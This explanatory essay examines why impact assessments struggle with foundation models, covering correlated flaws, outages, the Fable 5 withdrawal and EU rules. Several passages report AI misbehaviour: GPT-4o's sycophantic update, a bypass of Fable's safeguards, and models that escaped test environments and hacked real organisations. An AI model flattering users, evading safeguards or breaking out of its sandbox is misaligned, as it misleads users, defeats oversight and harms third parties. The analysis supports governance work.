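Sharing a model can also make the flaw less likely, because many products share the cost of safety work. If extra care reduced the single model's risk from 1% to 0.1%, the average number of flawed products would fall from 10 to 1. The standard deviation would still be about 32, ten times that for separate models. Sharing could therefore be better on average but still leave a small chance of a disaster that would be almost impossible with separate models.

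Real products fall between these cases, because adaptation removes some of a base model's flaws and models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the flaws of 1,000 separate models would raise the standard deviation from 3 to about 32, so people can overestimate how much safety comes from having many models on the market.

### Outages

A hosted model can become unavailable even when nothing is wrong with the model itself. Late on 9 June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's cloud servers from the network. OpenAI reported that error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT users and 25% for users of its API, which other companies' products use to send requests to its models. The outage was worst from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. Pacific time on 10 June. Engineers restored the service by stopping the automatic updates and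 reinstalling the software on the affected servers.

Most outages are shorter. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, a tracker that draws on users' complaints, recorded 22 ChatGPT incidents in the 12 months to 3 September 2026. They lasted about an hour on average and 22.5 hours in total, or 0.26% of the year. If a deployer had a second service that failed equally often but independently, both would be down at once for about three and a half minutes a year. With a third such service, all three would be down at once for about half a second a year.

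On 3 September 2026, three rival services did fail together. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, wrote that outages are common but that it was unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all to go down at once. Complaints about ChatGPT alone passed 35,000 in the United States, according to Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations:

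| Company | Stated cause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Routing error | About 34 minutes, with more errors later |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Infrastructure issue | Over by 9:16 a.m. Pacific time |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | Outage at its computing centre in Memphis | About three and a half hours for some services |

SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies evidently depended on the Memphis centre too. None of the three confirmed a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the outages overlapped by coincidence or because of a hidden shared dependency. Coincidence seems unlikely if independent services would overlap for only half a second a year, but that calculation assumes that all three are equally reliable and that outages are as likely at night as in busy hours.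 Users leaving one failing service might overload the next. Whatever caused these outages, a deployer can't assume that competing providers are independent, since they may rent the same computers.

### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The model praised people excessively, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out what happened:

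| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update |
| 26–27 April | Monitored early use, and by Sunday the 27th could see that the behaviour was wrong |
| Late on 27 April | Changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the problem |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guide reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. No one had intended the model to flatter users, so the behaviour was emergent in the 2021 sense.

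OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. Measuring whether people like the answers is a poor way to detect flattery, because people often like being flattered.

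OpenAI's central control of the model spread the flaw, but it also let the company replace the model for everyone in about a day, which it could not have done with downloaded copies. Restoring the old version could not undo any decisions people had already made on the new one's advice.

The repair was also quick partly because the flaw was conspicuous. A flaw that seriously affected only one user in 10,000 would still affect 50,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, but their complaints would be much harder to pick out. OpenAI had expected the April change to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year. An organisation's assessment of its staff's use of ChatGPT could therefore go out of date without the organisation changing anything.

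### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, both built on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners working on cyber defence.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes this as the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

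The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, for the government's position. Sacks said the method could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic described the method as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known.

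On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, nearly three weeks after its withdrawal. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered Mythos to the European Union in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost access days later.

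Fable also came back slightly changed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A company that had tested its product on Fable in early June would have needed to repeat at least some of those tests in July.

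Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department could impose the restriction immediately by letter, without public consultation. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but says it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

Other releases soon needed the government's agreement too. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government reportedly approved a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to compulsory licensing, although an executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled that out. It accepts that governments may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and calls for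 Congress to set the rules. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models under a transparent legal process.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the government still hadn't published its framework for these releases and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Deployers therefore had no public rules from which to estimate the chance of losing a model. The uncertainty may be worse abroad. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes an industry source who expected foreign customers to hesitate to commit to American AI.

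### The supply-chain designation

Customers can also lose a working model because of a dispute over how they may use it. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026, after the company refused to loosen those terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

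The courts have disagreed about the government's actions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

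Every provider that runs a model on its own servers has some ability to change or withdraw it centrally. OpenAI used this ability to undo the update that made its model flatter users. Customers who benefit from quick central repairs must also depend on the company that controls the model, and on any government that can give that company orders.

The dispute didn't end the government's use of Anthropic's models. Chatham House reports that the company's engineers were said to be helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations. If so, at least one agency apparently thought the model was worth keeping despite the designation.

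### Whether users can switch

DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites research by the investment firm a16z, which found that 81% of large companies use three or more families of models. These companies have alternatives if one fails or is withdrawn, but they may not have tested them for the same work. For example, a company may use one family for customer service and another for programming.

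The June withdrawal was a fairly easy test of switching models. Fable had been out for only three days, so few companies could have built much around it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Many businesses also seem content with an older model. In spending data from 70,000 businesses, published in August, Fable accounted for 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than the cheaper Opus 4.8 (Wright, 2026, *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*). Suddenly losing Opus 4.8 would probably have been much more disruptive.

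Switching takes longer when a model is part of a larger system. DoorDash said it might need six months to replace an embedded model, and the June withdrawal would have been over long before then.

Automatic switching is faster but can send work to a model that nobody has tested for it. The consultancy Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback and to choose a replacement according to the risk of each task. A temporary replacement can also become permanent by accident. The software company Cosmic, which had moved customers' automated work to Opus 4.8, warned in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that the work would stay there unless customers switched it back. Their original assessments would then describe a model they no longer use.

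Switching to a substitute model helps much less when the substitute shares the flaw. When Anthropic tested the behaviour behind the June order, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable. Fable had shown how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the test covered only a narrow set of tasks. But if the behaviour was dangerous, moving from Fable to one of these models would not have removed the danger.

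A substitute can help far more with an outage than with a model's errors. A second, independent service would cut a deployer's 22.5 hours of downtime a year by more than 99%. On two of Toups and colleagues' tasks, turning to competitors would have helped with less than half of the best commercial system's errors. Users also notice an outage at once, but they may never look for a substitute for a model that flatters them.

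Financial regulators have considered both kinds of failure. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), warned that a weakness common to widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It treated reliance on a few AI providers as a separate danger, especially where firms couldn't switch quickly. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reported that authorities were still at an early stage of tracking firms' use of AI and that data gaps made this harder.

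## Where an impact assessment breaks down, step by step

Many organisations already have to assess a project or system before going ahead. The steps they follow suit a single-purpose product much better than they suit a base model.

### Four kinds of assessment

Impact assessment developed around construction projects. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which dates from 1970, US federal agencies must publish an environmental impact statement before going ahead with a project that would significantly affect the environment, such as a dam. The statement describes the project, compares it with alternatives and forecasts its effects.

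European law takes a similar approach to personal data. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry out an assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, for example by profiling them to make important decisions. The organisation must describe what it will do with the data, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, and explain how it will reduce the risks.

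Canadian federal departments that automate decisions about people must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. The risk answers add up to a score out of 169, and the department deducts 15% from that score if its precautions earn at least 80% of the available marks. The result puts the system on one of four levels, with stricter requirements at the higher levels. A system that scores 90, or 53% of the maximum, is at Level III, "high impact". The deduction would lower its score to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. Departments fill in the questionnaire when they start designing the system and again before they put it into use. One completed form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, takes 20 pages to cover a single system.

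The newest of the four is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU AI Act. Before they first use a high-risk AI system, certain deployers must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often. They must also identify the groups of people it is likely to affect and the specific risks to those groups, and explain how humans will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or some kinds of insurance, so most private employers that use AI to screen CVs are exempt.

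The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, noted that the assessments had survived pressure to weaken or remove them. But deployers can fill in parts of the form by referring to their GDPR assessment, and EDRi warned that this could narrow the exercise to data protection.

### A screener with one purpose and one user

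Suppose that in 2028 a public hospital plans to buy software that reads nurses' job applications and recommends whom to interview. The vendor trained it for this task alone. The hospital can complete every step fairly easily:

| Step | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| Describe the system | It reads an application and gives it a score from 0 to 100 |
| State the purpose | To choose which applicants for nursing jobs to interview |
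| Identify those affected | About 2,000 applicants a year, of whom about 800 are suitable |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | It rejects about 10% of suitable applicants, who lose the chance of a job |
| Assign responsibility | The vendor answers for the scores and the hospital for its decisions |
| Choose the timing | After testing, and before the software scores a real applicant |

The 10% comes from a test in which senior nurses judge old applications and the hospital compares their judgements with the software's. Suppose the software rejects 14% of the suitable applicants who trained abroad and 9% of the others. If 160 of the 800 suitable applicants each year trained abroad, the hospital can expect to turn away 160 × 0.14 + 640 × 0.09 = 80 suitable people a year. It can also see that the software rejects suitable nurses more often if they trained abroad. It might then lower the pass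 mark, have someone read the rejected applications, or not buy the software.

These answers could be wrong, for instance if the senior nurses share the software's biases, but they are specific enough to check. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool for one task gives evaluators a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and that a second evaluator can repeat the test.

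Developers also do much of the assessment work while building such a tool. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study centred on policing, Relins and Birks (2026) explain that the developer has to define a correct answer, collect examples and measure errors to train the tool at all. This takes time and expertise, so there are few enough of these systems for regulators to keep up.

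With a foundation model, the hospital could instead write a prompt asking the model to rate nurses' applications, and have a working screener in an afternoon. That screener would still have one purpose, so the hospital could assess it in the same way. But the hospital could also start using it without ever measuring its errors.

### Describing a base model and its purpose

Now suppose the assessor works for the base model's provider and has to assess the model itself. The assessor can describe how the provider trained the model but can't list everything it can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even developers often struggle to predict how models will acquire new capabilities, and benchmark results alone can't reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Forecasts of pretraining loss don't solve this problem.

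Gaps in the description can make a system look safer than it is. Under the Canadian instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose a system would score 100 out of 169 (59%, or Level III) if the department could answer every question. If 30 of those points depend on questions it can't answer, and the lowest options score zero, the system scores 70 (41%) and drops to Level II. This matters little for a hospital's screener, which has few unknowns, but emergence creates many unknowns about a base model.

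Errors are also harder to define. A screener either recommends a suitable nurse or doesn't, but Relins and Birks point out that much of what people ask general models to produce has no agreed standard of correctness. For example, a summary of a witness statement could contain only true sentences and still mislead a detective by leaving out the part that supports the suspect's alibi.

The next step is to state the purpose, and most of the other steps depend on it. Under Article 27, the deployer describes its process in line with the system's intended purpose and lists the people likely to be affected "in the specific context". Similarly, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies Canada's rules to systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.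 A department therefore can't assign a base model one of the four impact levels until it connects the model to a decision.

A foundation model's provider could list some common uses, but they would vary widely. Wang and colleagues mention hiring, children's stories, legal documents and computer code. The main concern is bias in hiring, unsuitable content in children's stories, invented facts in legal documents and security flaws in code. These uses share mainly technical features, such as the model's size and the computation used to train it. Wang and colleagues therefore expect rules for the model alone to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

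### Who could be affected, and how badly

The hospital knows roughly who will apply for its jobs, but the list of people affected by a foundation model has almost no natural end. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories, which cover harms to individuals, society and the natural environment. The review includes the workers who process training data and the resources that computing consumes, so the people harmed may never use the model. Such a list can remind an assessor of an overlooked group, but it doesn't show which groups a particular model will harm. An assessor who copies all 14 categories into every assessment will learn little.

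To estimate likelihood, an assessor would normally use past cases or a test. The International AI Safety Report found that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks, so past cases often don't help. Tests run into a problem of scale. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a convenient rule:

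p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 tests without a serious failure, the hospital could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,000. With 2,000 applications a year, that means no more than about two serious failures a year. If a base model handled 100 million requests a day, the same result would be compatible with up to 100,000 serious failures a day. To be equally confident of no more than one a day, the provider would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

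The rule also requires the test cases to be a fair sample of real ones. The hospital can draw its sample from last year's applications, but nobody can fairly sample what people will ask a new model to do, because many of them will decide only after trying it.

The severity of a mistake depends on how the model is used. A wrong number in a short story harms nobody, but the same number in a patient's prescription could be fatal. The provider often knows best how frequently a model makes a certain kind of mistake, and the deployer often knows best what the consequences would be, so neither can estimate the harm alone.

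Adding up the deployers' estimates doesn't solve this, because the total doesn't show whether all the products could fail together. Article 27 doesn't require a deployer to consider joint failure, because each assessment covers one organisation's use of one system.

### Who is responsible

The vendor of the nurse screener knows how the hospital will use it, but the provider of a base model usually doesn't know what its model will be used for. Wang and colleagues explain that this matters legally because courts are generally reluctant to hold a company liable for harm it couldn't have foreseen. Many other organisations may also have contributed to the product. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) suggests working out which of them is responsible for each component and whether anyone has tested it.

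Working out which company is responsible for a harm is easier when the components stay separate. Wang and colleagues give the example of American product liability law, under which a component's supplier is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier was substantially involved in building it into the product. If a car's brakes fail, investigators can remove the brake pads and examine them. But fine-tuning changes the base model's parameters, so there may be no separate component left to examine. A court would have to reconstruct what each company changed and how the change contributed to the harm, which is slow and expensive.

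EU law partly deals with this by transferring the role of provider. A company that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, can become the provider in law. This could happen to the hospital if it turned a general chatbot into a screener. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original provider must then share its technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. It is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. (The makers of general-purpose models also have separate duties under EU law.)

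A provider can disclose only the limitations it knows about. For instance, when Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it unexpectedly became broadly misaligned. A company that had trained the model in the same way for a product a year earlier could have received every document OpenAI had and found no warning of this.

### Effects before release

The hospital has a clear deadline for its assessment, because its screener can't reject anyone until the hospital starts using it. Bommasani and colleagues made the same assumption about AI in general in 2021, writing that a system's direct social impact occurs when someone deploys it to people.

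Several disclosures in 2026 contradict this. In July, OpenAI revealed that a system it was testing had left its test environment and broken into another technology company. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had compromised three organisations' real systems, also during tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). One of the models was an internal research model that Anthropic didn't intend for general release, so it would have had no deployer to assess it.

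The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked* (2026) reports that nobody had noticed Anthropic's incidents at the time. Further cases from OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute followed a few days later, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic then found a fourth case of its own, from January, which its earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed.

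An assessment that starts when a company decides to release a model would have come too late for all these organisations. The AI Act helps little here because its Article 2(8), reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), generally excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, although other EU laws still apply. To cover such incidents, a provider would have to assess the tests before running them. It would then know even less about the model, since the tests are meant to find out what the model can do.

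### Waiting for a finished product

One response is to assess the products instead of the base model. This follows from the 2021 survey's point that specific systems with specific users are easier to reason about than an unfinished model. Bommasani and colleagues added that nobody can fully assess a model's harms without recognising how people will deploy it.

They still suggested that developers, many of whom control only the training, measure a model on a representative set of possible uses and publish the results, much as manufacturers publish data sheets for metals and plastics. An engineer can use a steel's strength rating to design either a bridge or a crane, but a model's test results are harder to apply across uses. Wang and colleagues note that prompting and fine-tuning can make the same model behave very differently even on seemingly similar tasks, and Relins and Birks argue that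 findings from one setting carry over poorly to another.

The same survey warned against relying on audits conducted only after developers have settled the design and decided on deployment. An assessor who waits for a finished product knows what to assess but may be too late to change much.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. Early in a technology's development, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. As he wrote in his book, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

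Some invented figures show how sensible decisions can lead to this result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a flaw that will eventually cause $50 million of harm, and that the provider could rule it out before release for $10 million. The expected harm is 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million, so the provider releases the model without the extra work. Two years later the flaw turns out to be real. By then, companies have built so much around the model that replacing it would cost $200 million, so they accept the harm. The provider would have spent the $10 million if it had known about the flaw at the start.

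Collingridge preferred technologies that people could correct cheaply and quickly after a mistake, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for, which include long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. The biggest foundation models have at least the heavy capital costs and the dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge also thought that a system of many small units left society with more options than one that depended on a few large ones, although it gave up economies of scale. Homogenisation instead saves money by having many products share a few models.

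Steinhardt made the connection in 2021, though without mentioning Collingridge. Steinhardt argued that emergence can quickly make AI systems look very different from today's, creating risks that aren't yet apparent. That makes it harder to know early on what needs controlling. Homogenisation adds inertia, because many systems depend on the same enormous datasets, which aren't easy to change. Steinhardt noted that even known flaws, such as harmful stereotypes, remained unfixed. This inertia makes late control more expensive. In the example above, emergence makes the 10% a guess and homogenisation raises the $200 million.

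The speed at which new capabilities spread makes both problems worse. Steinhardt estimated that a new capability takes between six months and five years to become ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond. In the EU, for example, Article 27 will begin to apply just over five years after the release of ChatGPT, partly because the Digital Omnibus delayed it.

Some of this was foreseeable, however. Steinhardt named hacking as a capability that might appear too quickly for people to respond, and also expected models to become deceptive. Five years later, models were breaking into real systems during tests. Steinhardt was right about the kind of risk, but an assessor in 2021 couldn't have used the prediction to work out which model would break into systems or whom it would affect.

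The argument about inertia also has exceptions. Sharing a model can make a late correction easier, as it did when OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. But OpenAI could return to a good earlier version. If a flaw comes from training data that every version has used, there may be no version without it.

Critics find Collingridge's contrast between early and late too simple. Genus and Stirling cite the view that people can also influence a technology in the middle of its development. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the conflict between knowledge and control is not just a matter of timing. Foundation models support this criticism because they don't have a single early stage and a single late one. Providers keep releasing new versions, so an organisation can depend heavily on a model it has only just begun to understand.

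### Electricity and computers were general too

Sceptics can reply that none of this is new. Electricity and computers also have countless uses, and governments made rules for particular ones, such as kettles, medical devices and bank records, without trying to predict them all. Wang and colleagues give similar examples from liability law, which doesn't hold telephone makers responsible for crimes organised by phone, or computer makers for harms planned on laptops. They recommend that regulators mostly target uses and consequences.

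Rules about a technology can go wrong. EU law on genetically modified crops covered plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes and may be at least as risky. A rule about the harm itself would have been harder to avoid.

This objection is persuasive for the hospital, whose main risks come from how it uses the screener. But electricity is much more predictable than a language model. A kettle's manufacturer knows what voltage to expect, and the kettle won't start doing something new when the power company upgrades its equipment. A product that relies on a model running on a provider's servers can start doing something new when the provider updates the model. Governments also regulate power stations and grids, not just appliances.

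Rules about uses don't reach every harm, either. The organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 weren't using the models, and no customer was either. Wang and colleagues accept that regulators may need to target the technology itself, but only when rules about uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of targeting it outweigh the harms.

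Electricity also shows that regulating how a technology is used doesn't prevent it from becoming entrenched. Genus and Stirling describe a cycle that Collingridge found in energy planning. Planners expected demand to grow, so they built more of the existing kind of supply. Consumers adjusted by using more energy, which appeared to confirm the forecast and made alternatives look riskier than they were.

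### Environmental forecasts were often wrong

Another reply is that impact assessments never predicted much, so foundation models haven't broken anything that used to work. This is partly true. Cashmore and colleagues (2004) note that what environmental assessments achieve is largely uncertain. Audits have found many inaccurate predictions, and the predictions tended to be least accurate where the damage was greater than expected.

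But those audits were possible only because the assessments had made definite predictions about particular projects. Culhane (1987), in *Forecasts And Environmental Decision Making*, tested the forecasts in a sample of American environmental impact statements. If a statement predicts that a dam will reduce the number of salmon by 10%, someone can count the salmon ten years later. *Towards increasing the utility of follow up in Canadian EA* explains that Canadian law built such checks into the process through follow-up programmes that test both the predictions and the measures to reduce harm. Canada's algorithm questionnaire has a milder version of these checks. Its instructions state that risks are difficult to anticipate fully, and tell departments to review their answers regularly and whenever the system's functions change.

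An assessment of a base model often contains no testable claim like the one about the salmon. For example, "The model could produce biased text in some contexts" is almost certainly true of every language model, so no later observation could prove it wrong, and the next assessor can't learn from it.

An assessment also has purposes other than prediction. Cashmore and colleagues report the view that disagreements about its purpose, and about society's values and priorities, can limit it more than technical faults do. An assessment that predicts a dam's effects poorly can still give the people in the valley a chance to object before construction starts. The hospital could consult nurses who trained abroad. The provider of a base model has no obvious group to consult, because many of the people the model will affect do not yet know that it will.

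### One review for many products

A shared model might even make assessment easier. If a thousand products use the same model, one team of experts can examine it more thoroughly than a thousand small companies could. Article 27 of the EU AI Act already allows some of this by letting a deployer rely "in similar cases" on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

For properties that stay much the same from product to product, this is an advantage. A hospital can't sensibly investigate whether a model's knowledge of chemistry would help someone make a weapon. But a shared review has the same weakness as a shared model, because any flaw it misses is missed for everyone. Suppose an expert review has an 80% chance of finding a particular flaw. If 20 deployers each did their own weaker review, with an independent 20% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would succeed is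 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The others would benefit only if that deployer told them. And if all 20 ran the same public benchmark, their chances wouldn't be independent, and they might all miss the flaw.

How much of one review can be reused for other products also depends on how similar the products are. A second hospital that hires nurses with the same model, the same prompt and similar applicants could reasonably reuse most of the first hospital's assessment. A police force that uses the same base model to summarise witness statements could not, because a test of how often the model rejects good nurses is almost no help in predicting how often it will leave an alibi out of a summary.

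## Assessing the model, its uses and the whole market

A provider can test a base model, and a hospital can test the product it uses, but neither can see how many other organisations depend on the same model. Proposals for improving impact assessment therefore divide the work among providers, deployers and outside bodies that can compare many companies.

### Stand-in tests and data sheets

In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues summed up their advice to developers as "Think ecosystem, act model". "Act model" refers to their proposal that developers test a model on stand-ins for its likely uses and publish the results in a data sheet, like those for metals.

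A metal's data sheet gives the conditions of each test, because steel that is strong at room temperature may fail in a fire. A model's data sheet would have to give the version, the prompts, the tools and the computation allowed for each answer. Otherwise a deployer can't tell whether its product resembles what the provider tested.

The provider also has to report each task separately. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of the letters it drafts and 10% of the medical notes it summarises. If the provider assumes that 5% of the work will be medical, it will report an overall error rate of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. If 40% of the work turns out to be medical, the rate is 4.6%, although the model hasn't changed. A hospital using the model to summarise medical notes needs the 10% figure rather than either average.

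Stand-in tests work best for uses and faults that people already expect, so they would probably have given no warning of GPT-4o's emergent misalignment. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted warning labels on research models that aren't fit to deploy. With these labels, other companies would at least know not to build on them.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that developers can and should do risk management before the final training run, when it is less of a burden. A developer could decide at that point, before spending most of the money, which test results would make it stop. It would have less evidence, though, because forecasts from smaller models still predict particular abilities poorly.

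### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU AI Act has required some of this work since August 2025. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language.

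Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and significantly affect the EU market. The effect can come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes products that other companies build on the model.

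The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

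| Part of the rules | What it does about emergence | What it does about homogenisation |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Covers capabilities without listing them | Covers harm that spreads through other companies' products |
| 10²⁵ threshold | Uses computation as a rough guide to unknown abilities | Ignores how many products depend on the model |
| Testing | Requires adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour | Examines one model at a time |
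| Incident reports | Can reveal behaviour that the tests missed | Can reveal the same fault in several products |

Computation is easy to check, and a provider can estimate it before training starts. But it is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. Patel and Han found that better data alone had cut the computation their small models needed by a factor of 12 in six years. If large models benefited as much, a new one trained with about 8 × 10²³ operations could match an older one at the threshold and avoid the presumption. The Commission is reviewing the threshold and can change it. A provider whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that it poses no systemic risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the number of business users, which comes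 closer to measuring dependence.

*Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", including risks from a model's development. This is broader than the assessment a hospital makes under Article 27, but each provider still assesses only its own models. If three providers' models all miss the same disease, no provider has to check whether the others' models share the failure.

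Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or a European standard. Those that follow neither must satisfy the Commission in another way. OpenAI applies the code through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the models it has released and, for some risks, models that only its staff use. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI defines systemic risk as a foreseeable single incident with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. A fault that killed one patient at each of 100 hospitals would meet that definition only if someone recognised the deaths as a single incident. A biased hiring model might never meet it, however many people the model rejected.

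The law is weakest before a model's release because it exempts research, but it can still apply to internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exemption for models that providers use purely for internal processes, but it doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A provider that builds a systemic-risk model into its own staff's tools may therefore already have placed it on the market.

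The Commission gained powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The Next Web, in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to €15 million, or up to 3% of global turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over AI agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the research exemption covers those tests, so the investigations could settle which stages of a model's life cycle the rules apply to.

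California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 cases in which agents had escaped from test environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards, according to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Arguing that a model is safe

A safety case, which is common in aviation and nuclear power, starts with a claim, such as "this model can't cause a catastrophe while our staff use it", and sets out the evidence and reasoning for it. Reviewers can then challenge the argument one step at a time. If they only have a list of test results, they have to work out for themselves what the results imply.

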